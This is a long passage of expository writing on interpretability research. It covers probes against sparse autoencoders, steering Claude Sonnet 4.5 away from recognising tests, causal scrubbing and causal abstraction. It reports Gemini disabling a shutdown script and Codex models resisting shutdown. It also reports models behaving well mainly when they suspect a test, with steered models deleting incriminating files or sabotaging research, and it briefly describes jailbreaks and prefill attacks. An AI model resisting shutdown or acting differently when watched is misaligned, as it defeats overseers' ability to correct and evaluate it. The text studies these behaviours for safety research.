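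The 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes further, arguing that anything someone hopes to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. It offers this as a guess at why Redwood Research left the field. This is at most part of the reason, given the low scores of the group's own explanations.

The most prominent researchers to switch to this view were at Google DeepMind. In May 2025, Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He now called this an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who argue this way criticise behavioural tests as unreliable but overlook equally deep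 problems in interpretability. He expected that neither approach would make superintelligence reliably safe without a breakthrough, with "reliably" meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommended combining many imperfect methods and including interpretability among them, partly because its errors should differ from those of the other methods.

In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Its approach, pragmatic interpretability, starts from a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are tested. The researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting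 and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail. The team thinks the field should also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on such tasks.

Some of this work involves no interpretability in the usual sense. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal after a warning that the system would shut it down before it could finish them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown did, Gemini always complied, and the researchers ended their investigation without examining the model's activations.

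### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Two cases did much to persuade the team. The first was its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers began by trying to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what to conclude when the error fell without reaching zero.

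The team then tried a task. In a 2025 write-up, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline was a linear probe, which computes

score = w·h + b

where h is an activation, and labelled examples determine the weights w and the constant b. This probe can draw on every number in the activation. Its rival was a sparse probe, which computes a similar score from only a few of the autoencoder's features, between 1 and 50 of them.

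The researchers expected the linear probe to do at least as well as the sparse probe on familiar prompts, but thought the sparse probe might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can more easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a sparse probe uses only a handful of meaningful features, which should come closer to the concept itself.

They therefore made the final test different from the training data. The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. It also included four jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to trick a model into complying, and harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new types of harmless prompt that look harmful, one of which asked the model to repeat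 the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the final test had 3,850.

Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data, but the sparse probe with about twenty features could, and it also handled new prompts of the same kind. It did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had hoped it would outperform the linear probe.

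Part of the reason is that the autoencoder had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of activations rather than the activations themselves, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary test set, with only familiar kinds of prompts, would have shown almost none of this loss.

The other possible reasons are harder to separate. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may lack the right features, or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these. The experiment and disappointing results from other groups led the team to cut back its research on autoencoders. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

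### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison like this needs a task that people outside interpretability care about, a simple baseline, a test on data unlike the training data, and equal effort on the method and the baseline. Equal effort is easy to neglect because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes that the promising earlier results each came from a single example studied in detail, with baselines of varying rigour.

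Smith and colleagues tried several ways to improve the autoencoders, which still did worse than the competing method. They suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little chat data, so they fine-tuned them on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also tried retraining from scratch and compared two ways of choosing the features. These attempts make the negative result more informative than it would have been after a first try.

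The autoencoder helped the linear probe in another respect. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoder was therefore useful in a way that the final scores don't show, although other researchers found such flaws by reading the texts that a linear probe responds to most strongly.

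The experiment also left almost no room to improve on the baseline, a linear probe that scored 0.999. It could show that autoencoders were worse than probes or about as good, but not that they were meaningfully better.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers many more datasets and uses a better comparison for this purpose. It tests whether adding sparse probes to a set of standard methods improves the whole set, not only which method does best alone. A method that is mediocre overall can then still count as useful if it works where the others fail. Sparse probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but the researchers couldn't find a way of adding them that consistently beat the standard methods alone. In the accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they argue that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear that the field is making progress.

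A commenter on the post thought it unfair to use the same layer of the model for every task, because a concept might correspond to a few features in one layer and be spread over many in another. Choosing the wrong layer would then hurt a sparse probe far more than a linear one. The commenter also thought the results didn't matter for anyone who only wants to use autoencoders to discover features. DeepMind's team similarly found autoencoders good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but worse than probes or steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

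### Subtracting one pair of prompts

In the second case, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release on 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files. The model never did. But more than 80% of the time it wrote that it might be in a test, so the perfect score could reflect either good behaviour or skill at recognising tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to separate the two. They recorded the model's activation at the end of the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario." and again at the end of "The following is a real scenario." Subtracting the second from the first gives a vector v that should represent the difference. While the model worked through the test scenarios, they changed its activation h at every token:

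h′ = h − αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real. The researchers tried four vectors from pairs of prompts like this one, and ten sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most produced rates of 1–5% or none. Ten random autoencoder features had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and produced no misaligned actions, so the result can't come merely from disturbing the model. The rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to a few per cent on a test of research sabotage but stayed at zero on one about financial crimes.

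In his talk, Nanda said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here and that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's had worked. The system card supports his second claim better than his first, because autoencoder features also suppressed the model's awareness of tests. In longer simulated conversations, Anthropic singled out the "fake or suspicious content" feature and the vector from the fictional and real sentences for causing several kinds of concerning behaviour. Anthropic adjusted the strengths by hand and scaled the two kinds of vector differently, so the experiment wasn't a fair comparison.

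The autoencoder also provided some of the evidence that there was something to suppress. When the researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version, features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on the misalignment tests. This use fits the DeepMind team's view of what autoencoders are good for.

Nanda's point about effort still holds. Making a vector by writing two sentences and subtracting the model's activations on one from its activations on the other takes minutes, whereas someone has to train an autoencoder before using it. According to his team, the autoencoder features didn't beat these simple vectors, despite the work the field had put into finding cleaner directions for concepts.

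### When nobody knows why a method works

If a method works for reasons that nobody understands, nobody can predict when it will stop working. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its vectors mixed awareness of tests with something like ethical behaviour. Subtracting them would then make the model act worse whether or not it suspected a test. The company considered this unlikely because the prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. In one transcript, however, the altered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about it, and Anthropic suggested the intervention might simply have impaired its thinking.

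No held-out test can settle this, because nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in situations it believed were real. The 8–9% figure is the largest effect from a set of vectors, applied at strengths that researchers chose because they had visible effects. It suggests that the original rate of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, but it isn't a corrected rate of misalignment.

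*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that similar steering made the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mention tests less often but had little effect on its rate of misaligned behaviour. Hua, who has run related experiments, guesses that changes in training had made the model less reliant on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. A commenter suggested that steering might instead stop a model from talking about tests while its awareness of them still influences what it does. The scores would look the same in both cases, but an explanation of how the model uses its awareness of tests could distinguish them, which is a good argument for wanting explanations as well as results.

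The explanation for Gemini's resistance to shutdown didn't fully apply to other models either. The research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave it priority.

DeepMind's team replies that methods for looking inside a model can also mislead people. Known cases support this, since an intervention on a model's activations can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. The team used to consider these methods inherently more rigorous than methods that use only inputs and outputs, but no longer does. It thinks rigour comes from trying to disprove a hypothesis and combining several kinds of evidence.

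The team also accepts proxy tasks as tests of understanding. For example, if refusing harmful requests depends on a single direction in the activations, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team wants researchers to state such predictions in terms of behaviour, and considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than "this feature is causally meaningful". Causal scrubbing partly meets this standard because it tests a prediction that a behaviour will survive certain activation swaps, but hardly anyone outside interpretability needs to know the result.

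### Whether proxy tasks resemble the danger

A method can also do well on a proxy task and fail at the real one. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

Prefill attacks raise a similar problem. A researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team found this to be one of the best ways to extract secrets from current models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* expected it to work less well on more capable models, because they would be more likely to recognize the trick. A method that looks inside the model might then work better, in which case today's comparison would have led researchers to choose the wrong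 method. The commenter suggested testing this by training current models to know about such attacks. Someone replied that artificial models were acceptable for narrow questions like this one, but preferred to study problems that arise in real models, such as Sonnet's awareness of tests.

The team's main safeguard is to ask whether success on the task would change anyone's mind about the larger goal. It tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when that happens. Researchers can also attach conditions to a task, such as forbidding anyone to read the model's outputs, to imitate the supervision of an AI whose work people can't check. But such a condition excludes some of the strongest alternatives to interpretability, so it needs a good justification.

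When no good proxy exists, the team usually advises waiting until models improve. One of its examples is deception by a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, a problem it considers extremely important. Waiting may be sensible, since work on a bad proxy could be wasted, but it means the approach helps least with some of the cases that worry people most.

### The "trap" critique

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that the approach confuses real progress in understanding a model with improvement on a safety metric. Research on a model's internals takes extra effort, yet it has to compete with methods that don't require it. The projects that survive will be those that beat the baselines, which may not be the ones that improve understanding. Over time, researchers end up judging their work by the metric instead of by what they learned. The post recommends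 committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

Its main example is the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's method for describing activations in English. The post predicts that the method will fail on both scoreboards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the description may include reasoning that never took place. This is a poor example, because the method led Anthropic's researchers to the faulty data behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers. They solved a practical problem and learned something true about the model, even though they couldn't trace how the method produced its descriptions.

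The general worry is harder to dismiss. DeepMind's team expects a new method to beat the baselines, but a new finding needs only to yield a correct, non-trivial prediction. However, the team also thinks that most findings about today's models matter mainly as evidence about which methods work, because future models will be so different. Someone who wants to know how networks compute, with no application in mind, would struggle to justify a project on those terms.

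Chris Potts defends that kind of research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He thinks AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to epidemiologists deciding they don't need genetics. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years.

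The team agrees that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team argues that there is already plenty, because researchers enjoy it, so one more researcher would do more good on a practical problem. It suggests that researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that could confirm their findings. It says they can keep exploring after that if they have good reason to, but they should decide consciously.

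The team's slow months in 2024 are weaker support for this than they seem. The team spent them improving a numerical score for autoencoders, which is also chasing a metric. The experience shows that a badly chosen metric can waste half a year, but it is little evidence of what curiosity-driven research would have achieved in the same time.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, relies more on curiosity. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The work on test awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Aiming for a higher rate of misalignment from the start would have ruined the experiment, because researchers could then have picked whichever vector made the model behave worst. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group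 can work this way because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to pursue. The DeepMind team doubts that many other researchers have both.

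## What passing a strict test does and does not show

False hypotheses can score 100% under causal scrubbing, as Redwood Research acknowledged when it published the method. This matters to the argument over strict testing. If every hypothesis with a perfect score were true, a developer could rely on a good score when deciding whether to release a model, and the test might be worthwhile even if it took a lot of resources.

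### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing can accept a claim that is exactly backwards, because it doesn't test how a component encodes its answer. Suppose part D of Redwood's toy model outputs True if at least one of the first two numbers is above 3, but a researcher claims it outputs True only if neither is. This claim sorts the inputs into the same two groups as the correct one, so the algorithm makes the same swaps and gives the same score. Redwood knew that the method tests only the groups, and thought this was enough for the hypotheses it cared about.

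To test a claim about numerical values, Redwood Research recommends splitting a component's activation into the predicted value and the remaining error, then claiming that the error doesn't matter. If the predictions for two inputs are 6 and 2 and the real activations are 6.1 and 1.9, swapping the errors changes the first activation from 6.1 to 5.9, which should do little harm. If the real activations are instead −6 and −2, the errors are −12 and −4, and the same swap changes the first activation from −6 to 2, which should lower the score.

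Vague hypotheses also pass more easily than precise ones, as the parenthesis checker showed. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) tried the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program took two digits from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and checked whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis that it checked whether x₀ > x₁ got a perfect score, because the two checks always agree on positive numbers. Anyone who took the hypothesis as a description of the program's steps would miss that it calculates reciprocals.

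The test did catch mistakes in more detailed hypotheses. Another program added four digits in a fixed order, and Scheurer and colleagues wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Swapping the first two digits correctly left the score unchanged, because their sum is the same either way. Other changes to the order lowered the score, and it fell further when a hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

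At the other extreme, a hypothesis can be so vague that it permits no swaps. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) describes an "explanation" in which every part of the model passes on the whole input. No two inputs are then interchangeable anywhere, so the algorithm changes nothing and the explanation always passes. Redwood holds that the method checks whether a proposed explanation is faithful to the model, and that people have to judge whether it explains anything. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis is.

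Errors can also cancel out in an average. One of Scheurer and colleagues' programs adds up a list of numbers that always ends in +1 or −1, then mistakenly adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, which allows the testing algorithm to replace it with the last number from any other list.

| Real last number | Number swapped in | Error before | Error after |
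|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average error is 2 both before and after scrubbing. With a baseline of 6, the recovered loss is 100%. Looking at each list separately would expose the problem, because scrubbing changes the error in half of the cases. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this, and Redwood told them it had started doing so. This kind of cancellation can happen only when the model makes mistakes, since no swap can improve on a perfect answer. Language models always make some mistakes when predicting ordinary text.

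A hypothesis can score better by overlooking a real connection. Suppose two components each add noise of +1 or −1 to a model's answer, always with the same sign. Together they shift the answer by +2 or −2, which adds 4 to the squared error. If a hypothesis treats the two as unrelated, the algorithm draws their activations from different inputs. The noise from the two components then cancels half the time, so it adds only 2 to the squared error on average. Redwood warned that a less accurate hypothesis could look better for this reason.

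The average loss can stay the same even if scrubbing changes what a model computes. A reader of Redwood's posts imagined a network that computes sin(x), scored on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, sin(x) and cos(x) both have a mean squared error of 0.5, so a hypothesis that made the scrubbed network compute cos(x) would leave the loss unchanged. The reader suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's instead.

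That would catch this case but not every similar one. If three components contribute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x), an explanation that mentions only one of them gets every output right but misses two thirds of the mechanism. Requiring an explanation to match every output also means it must reproduce any random noise in them. A commenter on Scheurer and colleagues' post argues that alignment researchers often don't need this. They may want to know why a model does well on one set of data so that they can predict whether it will do well on another, and the noise won't help them. This is a good reason to score by average loss for studying why a model performs well, but not for detecting a rare, harmful output, which might barely affect the average.

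Finally, a result holds only for the inputs tested. In an earlier example, part A of the toy model was hypothesized to respond to first numbers above 3, but it actually responded to those above 6. Scrubbing revealed the error when A received a 5. If the first numbers in the dataset were only 1, 2, 8 and 9, the false hypothesis would pass, because "above 3" and "above 6" would pick out the same inputs.

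Large datasets don't necessarily solve this problem. Redwood describes a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name in three exact positions and a particular last name in the positions after them. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the algorithm has nothing to swap it with. Researchers could write more examples, but they would need to know which ones to write. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it", because mechanisms that agree on the test data can behave very differently on other inputs.

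### Causal abstraction, the rival standard

Unlike causal scrubbing, causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change the model's answer. Suppose the toy model's input is (1, 2, 7). Neither of the first two numbers is above 3, so the answer is False. A researcher replaces A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), where the first number is above 3. In the high-level algorithm, this corresponds to changing the first check from false to true, so the model's answer should change to True. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. The researcher who got D backwards would find out immediately, because the predicted answers would be wrong.

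The full theory also requires a mapping from the model's internal states to the algorithm's values. If we change the model and then translate the result, every variable and the final answer must match what we get by translating the change first and making it in the algorithm. Writing out this mapping for a neural network would be a lot of work, so researchers usually compare only the final answers.

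Causal scrubbing is stricter in one respect. Suppose B feeds into D both directly and through C. Scrubbing treats the two paths separately, so it can compute B from one input for D and from another for C. An ordinary swap gives C and D the same value of B. Scrubbing can therefore test combinations of activations that the other methods never produce. Jenner and colleagues show that, as a result, each method accepts some false explanations that another would reject.

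| False explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part passes on the whole input | passes | fails | fails |
| Contains imaginary steps that don't affect the answer | can pass | can pass | fails |
| Causes errors that cancel in the average | can pass | fails | fails |
| Goes wrong only when separate paths carry different inputs | fails | can pass | can pass |

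Jenner thinks most of these differences are historical accidents, and that researchers could combine the strictest parts of each method. But even a test that combined all those parts might not lead to a single explanation.

### Many explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough that nearly every candidate explanation can be listed. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. A network could check whether at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are, or it could check separately for each input being true alone.

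The researchers looked for explanations in both usual ways. Starting with circuits, they removed everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They could label the units in each circuit as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with the units' activations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for places where interchange interventions gave perfect accuracy. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

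The problem got worse as the networks grew. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first method. No network had only one explanation under the circuit-first method, and fewer than 2% had only one under the algorithm-first method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

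These numbers overstate the problem for causal scrubbing. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the algorithm is. Causal scrubbing, unlike their tests, checks whether the parts an explanation leaves out affect the working network. It would therefore presumably reject many of the 85 circuits, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

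Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that different explanations can pass the same test. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. People who only want to predict or control a network might similarly be satisfied with any explanation that works. This view is more convincing for XOR than for a language model. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little noise, so explanations that agree on all four can never disagree about an answer. A test of a language model covers a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so explanations that agree on the test may make different predictions elsewhere.

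*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence narrows the possibilities to a class of equivalent explanations rather than a single true one. A safety argument that relies on a passed test should therefore work for every explanation in that class. Monitoring or removing a mechanism also requires knowing where it is, which a passed test may not show. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a model and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions even when that agreement doesn't show where the model represents each variable.

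### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR experiments, each variable of the algorithm had its own set of units. In larger networks, researchers often assume that a variable is spread over many units and train a mapping to find it. Distributed alignment search, the method that found the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP block, uses a linear mapping, so it looks for directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear.

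Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction, some mapping gives perfect agreement between any network that performs a task and practically any algorithm for that task. The proof relies on a few assumptions that they consider reasonable. For example, every input must produce a different activation at each layer, and each layer must have some activation that leads to each possible answer.

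Suppose, as a simplified example of why this is possible, that a unit takes the values 0.13, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.92 on four prompts. The values have no meaning, but they are all different, so a flexible mapping can use them as a lookup table. It can identify the prompts involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply whichever activation makes the network give that answer. The network then seems to follow the algorithm, although the mapping computed the answer.

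Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the Mary-and-John task. The hypothesised algorithm identifies which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a small neural network as the mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On another task, a yes-or-no question about whether pairs of items match, accuracy exceeded 80% on a small network with random weights.

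Linear mappings gave more sensible results. For the largest language model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task by itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) also gives evidence that linear mappings can combine unrelated features to imitate a hypothesised variable. In one experiment, a more flexible kind of linear mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the mapping too much also causes problems, because models seem to represent some concepts in non-linear ways that a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a mapping should be.

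Deliberately changing the test data can expose problems that an ordinary test on held-out data would miss. The mapping worked on held-out prompts that contained names from the training prompts, but its accuracy was low when the two sets had no names in common.

Philosophers have long had a similar worry, that almost any physical system performs any computation if the standard is loose enough. Many hoped that requiring the right causes and effects would rule this out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a new form of the problem, because the theorem's mappings satisfy the causal requirements.

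Causal scrubbing is less exposed because the researcher names the components in advance instead of training a mapping. However, Redwood allows researchers to rewrite a model in any form that gives the same outputs. A reply in the comments on Jenner and colleagues' post warns that if these rewrites are completely arbitrary, a hypothesis no longer makes a precise claim about the original computation. An automated search that chose rewrites for their scores could presumably exploit this. A pass is stronger evidence for an explanation if someone fixed the components and the form of the model before seeing the score.

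The 2026 position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* argues that researchers should state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. One common assumption is that a swap doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. The assumption may still be false, but readers who see it stated know what else to check.

### A test that can only refute

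Buck Shlegeris's defence of causal scrubbing doesn't depend on a pass proving anything. In the comments on Scheurer and colleagues' post, he said he regretted describing the method as a test of hypotheses and would rather call it a way to work out a strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with what the model does. If the two don't match, the hypothesis has a problem. Redwood's original post similarly compared explanations to arguments that later arguments can overturn.

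This is a good defence of strict testing as a research tool. There is also evidence that tests based on interventions catch errors that other measures miss. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten systems with known explanations, including electronic circuits, a gas and a compiled transformer. They paired the correct explanations with deliberately broken ones and tried more than thirty measures of validity.

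Only causal measures reliably separated the two, and only when they also disturbed the parts that were irrelevant according to the explanation. In six further experiments with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. A new measure that adds this check detected all six, and on most systems it needed at most about 30 interventions to detect a fault reliably. This supports Redwood's decision to resample everything a hypothesis leaves out. But the researchers built each mapping by hand for a system they already understood, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the measure would work on a mapping learned from a language model.

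Shlegeris also suggested making the test harder to pass. Causal scrubbing samples at random from the swaps that a hypothesis allows, but an adversary could choose the ones that make the hypothesis look worst. In the program that adds 2 by mistake, an adversary who always swapped in +1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3, and the false hypothesis would fail. One of the post's authors agreed that using the worst case would avoid their main examples of cancellation, but thought it might be a worse measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. Using the worst case also wouldn't help with inputs missing from the dataset.

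A hypothesis can fail the test even if it describes a circuit correctly. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a circuit and averages their answers. A hypothesis that describes only one copy treats the other as irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces the second copy's activation with one from a random input, and the score falls. The lower score refutes only the claim that the rest of the model doesn't matter, and the description of the first copy is still true. The error matters to someone who wants to disable the behaviour, since the second copy would still produce it, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the model uses.

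Scores between a clear pass and a clear failure are even harder to interpret. A few months after the method came out, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew what the scores meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the explanations his group had tested scored far lower, and he couldn't tell whether they were good enough for alignment work or too incomplete to be useful.

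He proposed using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what they let researchers do. For example, an explanation might help researchers construct an adversarial example, an input designed to make the model fail. This check would be more demanding in one respect, because the researchers would have to predict the model's behaviour on an input that wasn't in their dataset. They would use the recovered loss from Redwood's strict test to guide their research and treat success on a practical task as evidence that it worked, which is close to the approach Google DeepMind's team later adopted.

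## What strict testing costs, and whether automation lowers it

If recovered loss is mainly a guide in the search for better explanations, researchers will have to calculate it many times, so it matters how much computation and time this takes. The amount of computation depends mostly on how detailed the hypothesis is. The test itself needn't take researchers long, since one reader of Redwood's post wrote a limited version over a weekend, but finding a hypothesis worth testing can take far longer. This work also keeps researchers from other projects. Members of the Redwood team regret how long they spent on methods and infrastructure, and think other projects would have done more good.

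### Why the computation multiplies

Causal scrubbing samples a separate text for every path from the output back to the input. If each node in a hypothesis has three important inputs, and there are four such steps between the output and the raw text, there are 3⁴ = 81 paths. A single estimate of the loss therefore uses 81 sampled texts.

An ordinary run of the model takes much less compute because paths share components. If they share the same three components at each of the three intermediate levels, the ordinary run computes 9 activations, while the scrubbed run computes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. With ten steps instead of four, the ordinary run computes 27 activations and the scrubbed run computes 29,523, using 59,049 sampled texts. A stable average requires many scrubbed runs.

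The computation a test needs can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, according to a reply to a reader's question under Redwood Research's original post. The reply also mentions several efforts to fix this. The size of the model matters less. A claim about a single head in a very large model might need only a few ordinary runs per estimate, whereas a detailed claim about a tiny model can need many. In the test of the parenthesis checker that combined 51 inputs, 42 went into one head because the hypothesis treated the head's input at each position in the string separately.

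Researchers could avoid the growth by drawing one input per component and reusing the resulting activation on every path. But the test would then no longer treat each path separately, which is what makes causal scrubbing stricter than ordinary swaps.

### Cheaper ways to find a circuit

Most circuit researchers avoid this work by looking only for the connections that matter, without claiming anything about what they compute. ACDC, an automated search from 2023, ablates a model's connections one at a time and permanently removes each one whose ablation barely changes the output. One of its authors commented under Redwood's post that causal scrubbing is slow because hypotheses contain many paths, while ACDC is slow because models contain many connections. Searching 10,000 connections takes roughly 10,000 tests, which is a lot, but the number of tests doesn't grow exponentially with the number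 of connections.

Edge attribution patching replaces those tests with an estimate. Let m(a) be the model's score when a connection carries the activation a, and let b be the activation from another input. The estimated effect of the swap is

m(b) − m(a) ≈ (b − a) × (slope of m at a)

One backward pass through the network, the calculation that training already uses, gives the slopes for all connections at once. The estimate is good if the score changes roughly in a straight line. But suppose the score rises with the activation until both reach 1 and then stays flat. Swapping an activation of 3 for one of 0 lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG uses a few more passes to average the slope over several points between the two inputs. In this example, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average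 is 1/3. Multiplying that by the change in activation, −3, gives the correct answer, −1.

Both estimates rank connections. Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers average the scores over a dataset and keep enough of the top connections to preserve most of the behaviour, generally at least 80%. This averaging allows two mechanisms to end up in one circuit. A ranking also can't show whether a component checks that a number is above 3 or above 6. ACDC's author therefore sees automated search as a way to develop a hypothesis and causal scrubbing as a way to test one. The estimates save time at the start of a project, but the strict test takes as much work as before.

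### Proving how well a model performs

The strictest standard is a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, including Lawrence Chan from the causal scrubbing team, tried to prove statements of the form "this model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b".

Anyone can prove a bound on a model's accuracy by running the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof as long as possible. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to skip most of the inputs, so the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations, regardless of how researchers found them.

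Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copies what it attends to. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to varying degrees.

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
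|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Splits the model into its paths, and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the account of how the head picks out large numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| As in the row above, but with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five points lower. The next reduction in operations is only a factor of 16, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models' actual accuracy is the same throughout.

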